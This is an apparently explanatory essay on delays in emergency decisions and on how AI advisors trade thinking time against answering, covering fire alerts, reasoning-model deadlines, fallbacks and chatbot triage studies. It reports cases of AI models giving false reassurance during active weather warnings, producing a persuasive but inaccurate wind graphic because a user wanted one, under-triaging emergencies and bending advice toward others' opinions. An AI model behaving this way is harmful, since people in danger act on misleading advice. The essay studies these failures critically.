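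Citygate Associates concluded that there was no failure to request the orders sooner, because commanders didn't know about the westward spread until 2:18. It also pointed out that the main fire front hadn't crossed Lake Avenue when the orders went out, and was one block beyond it by 5:13. But embers were setting fire to houses well ahead of the front, so residents could be in serious danger before it arrived. Even if 2:18 was the earliest that anyone in command could have known, the alert still took another 67 minutes.

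Other reviewers have been more critical, partly because they asked a different question. McChrystal Group's *After Action Review of Alerts and Evacuations* (2025) found no single point of failure, but it found contradictory policies about who decides on evacuation warnings and orders, and an emergency management office with only 37 full-time staff. FireRescue1 reports that one person was sending alerts for three fires that night. According to Becker's *No single failure explains the devastation of the LA fires, report finds* (2026), a review for California's governor found that the fires overwhelmed a system never designed for them. The state auditor's report of December 1, 2026, cites delayed evacuation alerts, according to MyNewsLA's *Audit Finds Delayed Alerts in Palisades, Eaton Fires* (2026). These conclusions conflict less than the headlines suggest, because a commander can act reasonably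 within a bad system.

The warning system had no fallback for a fire that nobody could see. In January 2025, county policy did not call for warning areas next to those under evacuation orders, though commanders sometimes did so. If a rule had automatically extended warnings to neighboring areas when aircraft became unavailable, western Altadena would have been warned hours earlier.

### Where the time went

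The same few causes of delay recur in these cases, and an AI advisor could help with only some of them.

| Cause of delay | Example | What an AI advisor could do |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody noticed the signal | The Poyo ravine's rising flow | Watch the readings and raise the alarm |
| People noticed but didn't believe it, or didn't change course | Gunfire in Uvalde after police had called it a barricade | Point out the contradiction |
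| Nobody was clearly in charge | Uvalde | Ask who is in command, but not settle it |
| People waited for confirmation | Fire crews in Manchester | Pass on an answer that another service has |
| Officials had to write the message | Valencia | Produce a draft in seconds |
| Staff had to send it | Altadena | Fill in the areas and check them |

Drafting the alert was a small part of the delay in Altadena, although drafting gets the most attention from people selling AI. The first house fire west of Lake Avenue that investigators could match to a damaged building was at 12:55, and the alert went out 150 minutes later, at 3:25. For the first 83 minutes, commanders hadn't recognised the danger. They and the county's representative took another 42 minutes to choose the areas and pass them on, and the operations centre then took 25 minutes to prepare and send the alert. Software that wrote the message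 instantly would have saved less than 25 minutes, while using software to plot every reported address against the existing evacuation areas could have saved more than an hour, provided that somebody acted on the results.

That software would have had to work with unclear evidence. According to Los Angeles County, people called 911 about fires west of Lake Avenue as early as 10:50 p.m., but none of the locations in those early calls appear in the later damage inspections. Some callers may have seen small fires that went out, or a glow from farther away. An advisor that recommended an evacuation order after the first call could have been responding to a false alarm. By 1:00 a.m., though, it would have had reports from a battalion chief and sheriff's deputies. Those may have been enough, since with the losses assumed in the flood example, a chance of disaster of about one in twenty justifies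 an order.

Citygate Associates recommends that, at the start of a very dangerous fire, commanders appoint a specialist whose only job is to gather intelligence and advise them on whether their strategy is working. An AI advisor could do some of that job without being drawn into finding an engine for the next burning house, as the operations chief was. It could also have caught a smaller error, when the operations chief asked at 11:30 p.m. for orders in two areas that had already received them at 11:08.

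But no advisor could have seen through the smoke without sensor data, and commanders that night didn't have the satellite maps that the consultants used or the readings from most of the wind stations. An AI without that information might have made things worse. In *False Reassurance in LLM Severe-Weather Guidance*, Fadurudeen (2026) replayed 69 cases built from real US alerts through an assistant based on Anthropic's Claude. When the model had a neutral prompt and couldn't see the official alerts, 38% of its answers implied that conditions were calm while a warning was active. Telling it to disclose that it couldn't see alerts didn't help. With access to the alerts, it gave no false reassurance in either of the two set-ups tested.

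Altadena would have been a harder case, because there was no official order for the software to read. People on social media that night repeated that the fire was moving east, and Los Angeles County believes this made some residents west of Lake Avenue reluctant to leave. A chatbot summarising public information at midnight might well have also told them that the fire was moving east.

In Manchester, a shared AI log could have sent the 11:15 message that there was no shooting to the fire service within seconds. A shared radio channel could have done the same, but the services didn't use one until much later that night. Software helps only if every service connects to it, and getting agencies to connect has been the main difficulty for decades.

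Uvalde is where I would expect an AI advisor to help least.

The officers had guns, training and steady evidence, including the shots they heard themselves. A message such as "a child is alive in room 112 and the gunman is still firing, so treat this as an active shooter" might have corrected their misjudgment of the situation. They might equally have failed to act on it, as they had with earlier radio messages. Software can't make anyone enter a room, and it can't appoint a commander when each agency assumes another is in charge.

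### Alerts written by AI

Emergency managers are already using AI to write to the public, often without permission. *Would you trust an emergency alert written by AI?* (Bittle, 2026) reports that most agencies don't let employees use generative AI, but that experts think its use is probably already widespread in state and local disaster departments. Hundreds of companies are selling AI tools to these departments.

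There is good reason for the interest, because many officials write poor alerts that use jargon and leave out things they assume people know. The Valencia alert didn't say whether people on the ground floor should go upstairs, and a competent drafting tool might have asked about that. But the tool would have needed to know that a flood was already coming down the ravine, which the officials were slow to grasp.

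A chatbot's work can also be persuasive but wrong. In October 2026, after Hurricane Isaias hit the Gulf Coast, a county emergency manager in Alabama wanted people to take the risk seriously. He asked a chatbot for a graphic showing where a "sting jet" of high winds might strike, and it made one without checking whether it was correct. Laura Myers, who directs a public safety centre at the University of Alabama, told Bittle that it "did what he wanted it to do" but was not meteorologically accurate.

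According to Bittle, the benefit of AI-written alerts depends on whether people take them seriously. Trust also affects how quickly people act, because those who receive a warning often look for a second source before they move. If a label saying that AI wrote the alert led them to spend ten more minutes checking, the delay would cancel out ten minutes saved in drafting. Agencies could avoid much of this problem by having AI write templates that people check, test on residents and approve long before a fire. An official would then fill in only the place and the action, and could honestly put the agency's name to the message.

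### Two alerts that nobody should have received

At 8:07 a.m. on January 13, 2018, phones across Hawaii displayed a false alert saying that a ballistic missile was on its way and that this was not a drill. According to the US Federal Communications Commission, a supervisor had started an unannounced exercise at a change of shift. The recorded message included both the word "exercise" and the words "this is not a drill". One officer took it as real and sent the live alert. The officer confirmed it when the software prompted for confirmation, and nobody else had to approve it.

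The state's emergency agency established within about three minutes that there was no missile, but the correction didn't reach phones until 38 minutes after the alert. The agency had no template for a false-alarm message, and its staff weren't sure whether they needed federal approval to send one, though they didn't need it. Unclear authority and the lack of a prewritten message, which caused the delays in the other cases, also delayed the correction of this hasty alert.

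The state then required two people to send an alert. This precaution adds little delay if the second person is at the next desk, but it is dangerous if that person has gone home. The same confusion between a test and a real alert could also affect software. Fadurudeen found that test messages from the US weather service can enter an AI system as if they were real.

On January 9, 2025, two days after the Eaton fire began, Los Angeles County mistakenly sent an evacuation warning meant for people near a new blaze, the Kenneth fire, to phones across the county, which has about 10 million people. A correction followed about 20 minutes later. A congressional investigation found that staff had marked the right area, but that the software had probably failed to pass it on because of a network problem. The message also didn't name the place in danger, so people miles away couldn't tell that it wasn't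 meant for them.

Neither mistake is a reason to spend longer deciding whether to warn people. The decision to warn people in Los Angeles was right, and debating it for an hour would not have restored the lost map. A check before sending, such as "This will reach 10 million people. Continue?", would take seconds and catch the fault. Naming the area in the alert's text would have limited the harm even if the check had failed.

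### What the reviews leave out

Investigators study disasters, so they mostly see the occasions when waiting turned out badly. Suppose that on 100 windy nights a commander gets a stray report of fire beyond the evacuation area. Using the flood example's figures, ordering everyone out each time causes losses of 500 in total. If three of the nights become disasters and an early order would prevent all the harm, the orders prevent losses of 300, so waiting is the better policy. If ten become disasters, the orders prevent losses of 1,000, so ordering is better. In either case, reviewers would write much the same report about each disaster, saying that the commander had a warning sign but hadn't ordered everyone out. To tell which policy was better, they would also need to count the nights without a disaster, which usually nobody has recorded.

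Hindsight also makes outcomes seem more predictable, as the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff showed in 1975. The 11:49 p.m. report from western Altadena stands out in a table with seven rows, but at the time it was one of many, most of them about fires in the east. The warning about the Jet Propulsion Laboratory looks like a distraction only because the laboratory didn't burn. If it had, reviewers might have praised the commanders for giving it two hours of attention.

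Hindsight can also favour the people under review. Citygate Associates set out to judge commanders by what they could reasonably have known, which is the right standard. But it then uses satellite maps, which the commanders didn't have, to show that the fire front was still east of Lake Avenue. Someone who can't see where a fire is has more reason to warn the next neighbourhood. The fire department under review had also asked for the investigation, which is a reason to be more cautious about its verdict of "no failure" than about its timings, many of which come from records.

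Reviews can also run into conflicting memories. Fire department field staff recalled suggesting, in a call shortly before midnight, that orders should cover the Altadena foothills as far west as La Cañada, the next town. Commanders didn't recall this. Citygate Associates later found text messages, sent just after the call, that named only two areas in the east. McChrystal Group's *After-Action Review of Alert Notification Systems and Evacuation Policies* (2026) was amended to say that the texts do not confirm the staff's recollection. The texts don't disprove it either, since nobody recorded the six-minute call. A log of recommendations, like the one suggested earlier for AI advice, would have shown whether staff made the suggestion.

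Near-miss records would help cover the nights that official reviews leave out. In the US, pilots and air traffic controllers can report close calls confidentially to a system that NASA runs. Fire and police commanders could do the same for orders they nearly gave and for decisions to wait that turned out well. A short entry would be enough if it gave the time, the evidence, the estimated chance of disaster, the decision and what happened. Before learning the outcome, reviewers could also read logs that stop at the moment of decision, including some from fires that died out, and say what they would have done. Fadurudeen's test applies a version of this idea to AI by including 32 cases with no active alert. In those cases, a model that had alert data but only a neutral prompt still raised some alarm 87.5% of the time. A test built only from real disasters would not have shown this.

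Exercises can deliberately create cases of deciding too late and too early, and can give several teams the same evidence, but they are of little use if the organisers explain away the findings. An exercise about a year before the Manchester bombing showed the police duty officer becoming overwhelmed. Police Professional's *Chief constable apologises ‘unreservedly’ for ‘inadequate’ response to Manchester Arena bombing* reports that by 2017 the force was well aware this could happen in a real attack and had not done enough about it. On the night of the bombing, fire officers were phoning the duty officer to find out whether it was safe to go in.

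## How a language model divides limited time between thinking and answering

An AI advisor in any of those responses would also have needed time to work out what to say. Many language models now reason in writing before they answer. They produce both one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, so each extra line of reasoning delays the answer. In *Real-Time Reasoning Agents in Evolving Environments*, Wen, Ye and colleagues (2025) measured about 0.047 seconds per token for models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. At that speed, 1,000 tokens of reasoning take 47 seconds. Going by the Dutch figures given earlier, a delay that long in a cardiac arrest would lower the probability of survival by about 5%.

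### When more thinking is worth the time

Rational metareasoning is the study of when a program should stop thinking and act. Under the basic rule Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald set out in 1991, a program should keep computing as long as the expected improvement in its decision is worth more than the time the computing takes. *Monitor-Generate-Verify (MGV)* (2025) similarly defines the value of a computation as the expected improvement minus a penalty for deliberating. The value of a computation is close to the value of information, except that the program does more with the facts it has instead of getting new ones.

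*Reflection and Action Under Scarce Resources* (Horvitz, Cooper and Heckerman, 1989) describes a 75-year-old woman in intensive care who suddenly has trouble breathing. If her lungs are failing, she needs a mechanical ventilator at once, or her heart may stop. If the trouble is mild, a ventilator could keep her in hospital for a long time and expose her to pneumonia. A program calculates the probability of respiratory failure from a large network of medical facts, and it has to choose between making a recommendation now and continuing to calculate.

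The program starts with a wide range for the probability of failure and gradually narrows it. On the computer Horvitz and colleagues used, the range halved about every 36 seconds. Suppose the ventilator is the better choice whenever the probability of failure is above 40%. After 36 seconds, the range might be 30% to 80%. If every value in that range is equally likely, the finished calculation has a one in five chance of coming out below 40%. Even then it would be at most ten points below, so using the ventilator would be a small mistake on average, while more delay could lead to a cardiac arrest. After 72 seconds, the range might be 45% to 70%, and no further calculation could change the recommendation. In their tests, the answer could cross the threshold well before the calculation finished.

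Deciding whether to keep thinking also takes time. Horvitz and colleagues suggested doing much of that analysis in advance. Callaway, Gul and colleagues (2018) developed a method that lets a program learn which computations are worth doing. They reported that it was useful in an emergency management scenario, even after counting the time spent choosing them.

Language models don't reliably make this trade-off on their own. *When Should an In-Context Learner Expand Its Hypothesis Space?* (2026) cites a finding by Fan and colleagues that when reasoning models divide a shared token budget among questions, they respond only weakly to how many points each question is worth. An advisor with the same weakness might spend as long reasoning about a grazed knee as about a severed artery.

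Models can do better if developers make the choice between thinking and answering an explicit step. *Thinking Before Thinking* (2026) tested an agent that first decides what further work is worth doing, and the agent beat the usual approach in every comparison at the main budget settings. But it also used more of its budget than the alternatives did. The result shows that the agent used its budget well, but not that it would know when to stop early in an emergency, such as when someone is bleeding.

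### Always having an answer ready

A program can reduce the harm from interruptions by always having a usable answer. Computer scientists call such a program an anytime algorithm, and *Using Anytime Algorithms in Intelligent Systems* (Zilberstein, 1996) surveys ways to control systems built from several of them. A route planner for ambulances, for example, could find a passable route in a second, then keep looking for a faster one until the driver sets off.

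Researchers test whether language models behave in this way by interrupting their reasoning. *Budget-Aware Anytime Reasoning with LLM-Synthesized Preference Data* (2026) cuts off the reasoning at several points and scores the answer the model gives at each one. *Are Large Reasoning Models Interruptible?* (Wu, Miroyan and colleagues, 2025) used a similar test on mathematics and programming problems and found that the models were nearly anytime, since accuracy generally rose the longer a model had reasoned before the interruption.

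Interrupting the models still caused problems. When the software stopped the reasoning early, some models kept reasoning inside the answer, which could make it up to ten times longer. Cutting off the reasoning at ten seconds therefore doesn't guarantee an answer at eleven. When the researchers asked a model partway through to answer faster, it sometimes stopped reasoning immediately and gave a wrong answer. Wu and colleagues call this "panic", and it caused over 90% of the new errors that followed such requests.

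Accuracy fell most, by up to 60%, when new information changed a fact late in the reasoning, mostly because the model failed to accept the change and use it. Adding a short instruction solved the problem on easier mathematics but only reduced it on harder tasks. Facts often change in an emergency. A caller may report that a man has fainted and then, while the model is still reasoning about fainting, that he has stopped breathing. After a change that important, it may be safer to abandon the old reasoning and get a quick answer to the new situation.

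Training may also help a model divide its time. *Avoiding Overthinking and Underthinking* (2026) describes a training method that cuts off a model's reasoning at many lengths and rewards correct answers at each one. This encourages the model to reach a good answer early, which a single deadline doesn't.

### Why the best answers may arrive late

Developers usually report the quality and speed of a model's answers separately. Barazandeh, Lundell and Lugo-Martinez (2026), in *Late but Valuable*, show that separate reporting can exaggerate the benefit of thinking. In their simulated laboratory, a model has to accept or reject a sample before the next step begins. If its answer is late, the system rejects the sample by default.

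The model's contribution is the share of its answers that arrive on time, multiplied by the average gain of those answers over the fallback. Using the average gain across all answers overstates the contribution if the model is slowest on the cases where its answer helps most. Suppose half the answers arrive on time and gain 0.05 on average, while the late ones would have gained 0.35. The average across all answers is 0.2, which gives an estimate of 0.1. The actual contribution is half of 0.05, or 0.025, a quarter of that estimate.

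To derive the general formula, let *t* be the share of answers that arrive on time, *E* their average gain, and *L* the average gain of the late answers.

- The average gain of all answers is *tE* + (1 − *t*)*L*.
- The estimate multiplies this by *t*, which gives *t*²*E* + *t*(1 − *t*)*L*.
- The real gain is only *tE*, because late answers contribute nothing.
- The estimate is therefore too high by *t*(1 − *t*)(*L* − *E*).

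The error is the on-time share times the late share times the gap in value between late and on-time answers. In the example, it is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.075, the difference between 0.1 and 0.025. The error is zero if every answer is on time or if late answers are worth as much as on-time ones. If late answers are worth less, the estimate is too low instead of too high. For a given gap in value, the error is largest when half the answers are late.

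Barazandeh and colleagues then looked for this error in a real model, Claude Haiku 5.5, which has a fast mode that answers directly and a thinking mode that can reason first. Without a deadline, thinking cut the average loss from poor decisions by about 79%. Much of the improvement came from avoiding pointless delay, because the fast mode often asked for more work on a sample when there was no time left to do it.

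Next, they recorded one answer from each mode for 1,200 new cases and replayed the arrival times against a deadline of 2.1 seconds. Only 45% of the thinking-mode answers arrived in time. Those gained about 0.05 on average, while the late ones would have gained about 0.25. In 96% of the on-time answers, the model had skipped the reasoning. The usual estimate of the gain from thinking mode was 0.073 per decision, but the real gain was 0.023. The formula accounts for the difference, since 0.45 × 0.55 × 0.20 is about 0.05.

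Some of this error came from how varied the cases were. Comparing only similar cases lowered the estimate to 0.047, still twice the real gain. At this deadline, thinking mode delivered less than half as much as fast mode. A repeat with 300 new cases confirmed that the usual estimate was too high, but not that fast mode was better.

In a comparison of four models from the same company, Claude Opus 5.5 typically took 2.8 seconds on easy decisions and 7.8 seconds on hard ones. It chose the best action in 88% of the hard cases, against 17 to 28% for models that answered without reasoning. But a 2.1-second deadline usually left too little time for that reasoning, and no model gained more than 0.044 per hard decision by then, out of a possible 0.422. A fast model did best with the 2.1-second deadline, and an accelerated version of Opus did best with deadlines of 4 seconds or more.

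These results also depend on when timing starts. Barazandeh and colleagues ran one version in which time counted from when a measurement became available, rather than from when the software sent its request. Preparing and spacing out the requests typically took 4.6 seconds, so almost every answer missed the 2.1-second deadline in both modes. When a patient collapses, the delay starts at the collapse and includes the time someone spends finding a phone and typing.

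Heavy demand slows answers further. The researchers ran a smaller model, Qwen3-8B, on a single processor and raised the number of simultaneous requests from 8 to 56. The share of thinking-mode answers that met a 45-second deadline fell from 79.2% to 1.4%. An operator watching only the processor's total output would have missed the problem, because total output tripled while each answer was generated about half as fast. Fast-mode answers still arrived in about 14 seconds on average. Many people ask for help at once during a disaster, so developers should test an AI advisor under that load and have it switch to short answers when demand is high.

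All the decisions in the study concerned simulated samples of optical fibre and tiny semiconductor crystals, so the numbers can't be applied to emergencies. The formula still applies because it follows from arithmetic alone and holds for any task with a strict deadline. An emergency advisor seems likely to be slowest on the cases where its advice matters most, since hard cases take longer in most kinds of work, but developers would have to measure this.

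Many emergencies have no strict deadline. Advice that arrives after three minutes is less useful than the same advice after one, but usually better than none. Evaluators can account for this by scoring each answer by how useful it would be when it arrived. This would show whether the best answers are also the slowest, which separate averages for quality and speed would not show.

### Tests in which the world keeps moving

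Wen and colleagues studied a problem in which the situation changes while the model thinks, which makes it harder than a laboratory task where the sample stays the same. Their Real-Time Reasoning Gym has three simple video games that advance at a fixed rate whether or not the model has chosen a move. If it hasn't, the game applies a default action, such as continuing in the same direction. In one game the player crosses a busy road, so continuing can mean being hit by a car.

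The study compared three kinds of agent. A reactive agent answers within every step of the game, a planning agent reasons across several steps, and a combined agent does both at once. In the combined agent, a fast model picks each move from the latest view of the game and can read the unfinished reasoning of a slower model. Scores range from 0 to 1.

As the games got harder, the reactive agent's average score fell from 0.89 to 0.15, because it took immediate rewards and walked into traps. The planning agent's score fell from 0.92 to 0.05 as time pressure rose, because it was following plans for situations that no longer existed. The combined agent's score fell less, from 0.88 to 0.50 as the games got harder and from 0.90 to 0.58 as time pressure rose. When Wen and colleagues cut a reasoning model off at the end of each step, it scored 0.01 because it usually produced no move, compared with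 0.39 for a model that didn't reason at all.

A check with real clocks gave the same ranking, although each step of the game lasted six minutes. Most emergencies move far faster than that, and many current models respond much faster. But newer models still have the problem. *The World Won't Wait* (Pan, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 180 tasks in six types of game, which either paused during each response or kept running. When the games paused, GPT-6.1-sol, which took about 19 seconds to respond, beat a fast decision model called Jev in five of the six types. When the games kept running, GPT-6.1-sol scored 1.51 out of 100 and Jev scored 13.51.

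An evaluation that pauses events while a model thinks can therefore rank two models in the wrong order. A hospital that chose an AI advisor by its score on written cases would be relying on that kind of evaluation. Speed alone isn't enough either. One model answered in 0.41 seconds but scored only 1.65, and no model scored above 16.62.

Pan and colleagues got better results from the slow model by using it between games. It analysed Jev's failures, tried out corrections in paused games and wrote short instructions for Jev to follow. After two rounds, Jev's average score rose from 13.51 to 24.19, with no help from the slow model during play. Emergency planners do something similar when they set a trigger point in spring for a fire in August. A slow model could spend hours analysing a chemical plant's likely accidents, then write and test rules for a fast model to follow during an accident.

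Developers can also train a model to manage its own time. Schneider, Schneider and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in Real-Time*, trained a small model on two games that kept running while it reasoned. They added each new view of the game to the model's reasoning as it appeared and shortened the time between steps as training went on. When they cut the time per step to an eighth in the final tests, this model lost 18% of its reward on the kinds of task it had trained on and 31% on an unfamiliar kind. A model trained on games that paused while it reasoned lost at least 97%.

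Each part of the training helped. On the game Snake, at the highest time pressure, the model trained on games that wait for it scored 0.02. Training on games that keep running raised the score to 0.55, adding new views of the game during reasoning raised it to 0.60, and gradually increasing the time pressure in training raised it to 0.85. The gradual increase helped much less on the unfamiliar task at the same time pressure. The trained model also beat one that acted without reasoning, so brief reasoning can help even when there is very little time for it.

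These games give the model frequent, clear feedback and thousands of attempts. Real emergencies provide neither, so training a model for them this way would depend on simulators that are realistic enough.

### Whether models notice time passing

A model can't tell how much time has passed unless something in its text indicates it. It could in principle use the number of tokens to estimate how long its own answer is taking, but it can't see whether a user took five seconds or five minutes to reply. Wang, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *Discrete Minds in a Continuous World*, asked six models which of two AI responses had taken longer to produce. With no times shown, the models were right in 67 to 92% of cases, mostly when they judged by length.

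The same researchers added phrases such as "I'm in a big hurry right now" to about 2,000 questions. Answers became about 11% shorter on average for common-sense questions and 6% shorter for difficult science questions, with little or no loss of accuracy. Even an 11% cut would only shorten a 40-second answer to about 36 seconds. Wang and colleagues also acknowledge that a model may associate being quick with being brief without understanding time.

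The hurried wording did no harm in Wang and colleagues' tests, but requests for speed caused panic in Wu and colleagues' tests. This may be because Wang and colleagues included the urgency in the original question, while Wu and colleagues interrupted reasoning already under way. If so, an advisor should learn the time limit at the start.

Telling a model its time limit once may not be enough over a longer conversation. In *Real-Time Deadlines Reveal Fragile Temporal Adaptation in LLM Strategic Dialogues* (Sehgal, Guntuku and Ungar, 2026), pairs of AI agents had four to six minutes to negotiate a job contract, and each message used as much time as it would take to say aloud. GPT-5.1-chat-latest reached a deal in 4% of negotiations when the agents were told the time limit only at the start, and in 32% when each message also showed the seconds remaining. With these reminders, the agents were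 more willing to accept offers, though the offers were no better.

The model could make a deal, since it reached agreement at least 98% of the time when the limit was a number of turns instead of minutes. More surprisingly, a repeated reminder that the deadline was approaching and that it should act with urgency worked better than the countdown, even though the reminder didn't include the time left. Apparently the model didn't infer from "137 seconds left" that it should stop bargaining.

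In this negotiation, settling was nearly always better than running out of time, so pressure to settle helped. In an emergency, waiting for the next gauge reading is sometimes right, and an advisor that gets "act with urgency" in every message might recommend an evacuation too soon. Messages that give both the time and its consequence would probably be better, such as "The road floods in about 12 minutes. Leaving takes 10. Recommend an action now." The software should take those figures from a clock and a plan, not from what a user types.

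Sehgal and colleagues found that the effects varied widely between models. Showing the remaining time clearly helped in five of the ten set-ups they tested. Telling agents to keep track of time themselves raised one model's deal rate from 2% to 36% but slightly lowered another's. One small model reached deals in almost a third of negotiations with reasoning switched off, but in at most 3% with it switched on, because it used up the time thinking. Developers therefore can't assume that a prompt that makes one model hurry will work on its successor, and ordinary software outside the model needs to enforce the deadline.

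### A quick instruction, then a better one

An AI advisor can start a fast answer and a considered one at the same time. Barazandeh and colleagues tested a rule that uses the thinking-mode answer if it arrives on time, the fast answer if it doesn't, and a fallback if neither arrives. In a replay, this did slightly better than whichever single mode was best at each deadline, by 0.0077 per decision, and cost 1.78 times as much as thinking alone. A live test was inconclusive. Their system could carry out only one action, whereas a person can start on one instruction and then receive another.

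Suppose a worker writes that cleaning liquid has splashed into a colleague's eye, and attaches a photo of the bottle. The language model could reply in stages.

| Time after the request | What the software does | Message |
|---|---|---|
| 2 seconds | The fast mode answers from the text alone | "Hold the eye open under gently running tap water now and keep rinsing. I'm checking the label. Update within 30 seconds." |
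| 18 seconds | The thinking mode finishes reading the label and the safety guidance | "Keep rinsing. This is a strong alkali and can go on burning the eye. Put the phone on speaker and call an ambulance now." |
| 30 seconds, if the thinking mode hasn't finished | A timer sends a message written in advance | "I couldn't identify the liquid. Keep rinsing, put the phone on speaker and call an ambulance now." |

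The opening instruction to rinse the eye is right for almost any liquid, and if the bottle turns out to contain mild soap, rinsing won't have hurt the colleague. Because the rinsing has already begun, the wait for the next message is less harmful, and the 18 seconds of reasoning delay only the call for an ambulance.

*Intelligence Under Time Constraints* (Zhang, 2026) proposes judging a system by the quality of what it has delivered by the deadline. By that standard, a quick reply that only acknowledges the request, such as "Let me think", earns no credit for an answer that arrives after the deadline.

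The main danger is that the opening message will keep influencing the worker after later messages correct it. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman showed in 1974 that people adjust too little from a starting point, even a meaningless one. They spun a wheel of fortune and then asked people what share of United Nations members were African countries. The typical guess was 25% when the wheel stopped at 10 and 45% when it stopped at 65. If an advisor begins with "This is probably mild irritation", the worker may discount a later warning about a chemical burn. The opening message should therefore give an action without a diagnosis.

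People may also never see the correction, because someone holding a colleague's head under a tap isn't looking at a phone. The first instruction may be the only one they read, so it has to be safe to follow for as long as the emergency lasts. The instruction should be "Keep rinsing" rather than "Rinse for five minutes", because a strong alkali takes much longer to rinse out. The software should speak later messages aloud if it can.

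If the fast mode's answer was to rinse for five minutes, the correction has to cancel that instruction explicitly: "Change: don't stop after five minutes. Keep rinsing until the ambulance crew takes over." If the message only explained the chemistry of alkalis, the worker would have to notice the contradiction themselves. Every update should begin with whether to continue or change. Small improvements may not be worth sending, since each new message makes the worker stop and read.

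The model may also look for reasons to support its own opening message if it sees that message before it starts thinking. Developers could have it think from the original report alone and compare the two answers only at the end. It still has to compare them, because the worker has already started acting and the next instruction has to follow on from what they have done.

Software can gain more time by starting work while the caller is still speaking. Zhang points out the risk that this early work, though it has more time to finish, rests on less evidence. In an invented example, a program reads a stream of events and may not learn the question until the end. If it guesses the question and prepares only that answer, it is on time only when the guess is right, which is 60% of the time. If it instead indexes all the events, it does more work but can answer any of the possible questions on time.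 An emergency advisor could likewise look up the caller's address and the nearest defibrillator before it knows what is wrong.

Callers also correct themselves. If a caller first says that the patient is an adult and then that he is a child, an earlier summary or dose calculation could still depend on "adult" even after the word is deleted from the notes. Zhang suggests that software may have to redo its work from the facts that still hold, which uses up some of the time it gained by starting early. For something like a dose, redoing the work is clearly worthwhile.

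None of these studies tested staged messages on people in an emergency. The case for such messages rests on the timing results and on what psychologists know about first impressions. A trial could measure how soon people act, how many notice a correction and how many follow it.

### Choosing the fallback action

A system with a deadline has a fallback even if nobody chose it, as with the unattended desk at the chemical plant. In the running games, the character keeps moving as before. When a chatbot stalls, the user sees a blank screen and keeps waiting. In the laboratory study, the default was to reject the sample, which was safe because it wasted only the sample. When Barazandeh and colleagues rescored the answers as if late ones led to accepting the sample, late answers became far more damaging.

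The fallback should suit the cases in which the model is late, since it takes effect only then. Those cases are often the hard ones, so the best fallback for them may differ from the best one for the average case. Suppose an advisor handles 1,000 cases, of which 100 are dangerous. Sending help causes a loss of 20, and failing to send it in a dangerous case causes a loss of 100, so help is worthwhile when the probability of danger is above 20%. The overall rate is 10%, which suggests waiting, but the rate among late cases could be above 20%.

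Suppose the model is late in 200 cases and 60 of those are dangerous. Waiting in all 200 would cause a loss of 6,000, while sending help to all of them would cause a loss of 4,000. Sending help is the better fallback because 30% of the late cases are dangerous. Developers can find this rate during testing by letting the slow answers finish and checking what they recommend.

The fallback has to start early enough to leave time for the action itself. At the chemical plant, where the siren had to sound within two minutes, a fallback that started after three would be useless. The fallback should also work when the model fails. A message stored on the phone can appear even if the network is down, but a second model on the same overloaded server probably can't answer in time.

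Some situations have no action that is safe in every case. In a high-rise fire, staying in a flat may be right on one floor and fatal on another. The best fallback is probably the building's fire plan or, if someone will answer, a direct connection to the fire service.

A fallback can also cause trouble if many people receive it at once. With 56 requests in the load test, almost every thinking-mode answer missed its deadline. If a city's AI advisor failed that way after an explosion and fell back on telling everyone to call an ambulance, calls from thousands of people with minor cuts could keep the badly hurt from getting through. Planners should therefore agree in advance with the ambulance service on a separate fallback for mass emergencies. It could tell people how to stop heavy bleeding, list the signs that mean they should call at once, and direct everyone else to a treatment point.

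## Advice to the public: asking, hedging or sending for help

Telling everyone to call an ambulance can overload the service, but telling too few people to call leaves some people at home with an emergency. A chatbot has to judge who should call using only what the user types. Several research teams have tested how well chatbots do this, and their results depend heavily on which emergencies they chose and how they let the chatbot answer.

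### The ChatGPT Health test

The best-known test is *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues, 2026). OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a health feature, in January 2026, and within days the researchers gave it 30 short scenarios, each in two versions, one with only symptoms and medical history and one that added measurements such as blood tests. They presented each of these 60 cases in 16 ways, varying the patient's race and sex, whether the patient faced an obstacle such as a lack of insurance, and whether the patient quoted someone else's view of the symptoms. This produced 960 answers.

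The prompt required one of four letters, which ranged from monitoring at home to going to the emergency department now. Three doctors had independently decided how urgent each case was. In half of the vignettes they considered only one letter correct, and the headline results come from those:

| Correct advice | Answers | Correct | Not urgent enough | Too urgent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monitor at home | 128 | 35% | – | 65% |
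| See a doctor within weeks | 128 | 93% | 6% | 1% |
| See a doctor within 24 to 48 hours | 160 | 77% | 1% | 22% |
| Go to the emergency department now | 64 | 48% | 52% | – |

In 52% of its answers to emergencies, ChatGPT Health advised seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours. It also recommended more care than necessary in 65% of the cases that patients could have monitored at home, mostly a routine appointment and never a visit to an emergency department.

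The 52% figure is 33 of 64 answers, all based on four vignettes that describe two emergencies, each with and without measurements. One is a worsening asthma attack, and the other is diabetic ketoacidosis, in which a lack of insulin makes the blood dangerously acidic. ChatGPT Health under-triaged the asthma attack in 28 of 32 answers and the ketoacidosis in 5 of 32, according to the supplement to *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*. Changing a patient's race or insurance doesn't create a new emergency, so we learn much less from 64 answers about two conditions than we would from 64 different cases. A peer reviewer of Ramaswamy's paper made a similar point about the full set, writing that the model "isn't truly being stress tested 960 times".

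The researchers also tested ChatGPT Health on four textbook emergencies: stroke, a severe allergic reaction, meningitis and a tear in the aorta, the body's main artery. It gave the right advice in all 128 answers. Including these answers would have lowered the headline figure from 52% to 17%. But the researchers ran these tests more than two weeks after the main one, possibly on an updated model.

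The asthma answers still show a worrying kind of mistake. ChatGPT Health mentioned early signs that the patient wasn't breathing well enough, then discounted them because the patient could still speak in full sentences. It assessed the patient's condition at that moment, although the danger came from how the attack was progressing after 12 hours of wheezing and four uses of an inhaler.

Other people's opinions could also change the advice. In cases where the doctors accepted either of two neighbouring letters, ChatGPT Health shifted its recommendation in 3.3% of answers when no such opinion was given and 13.3% when one was (odds ratio 11.7, 95% confidence interval 3.7 to 36.6). The odds ratio is larger than the fourfold rise in the percentages because the statistical model compares answers to the same vignette. The interval is wide because there were only 40 shifts.

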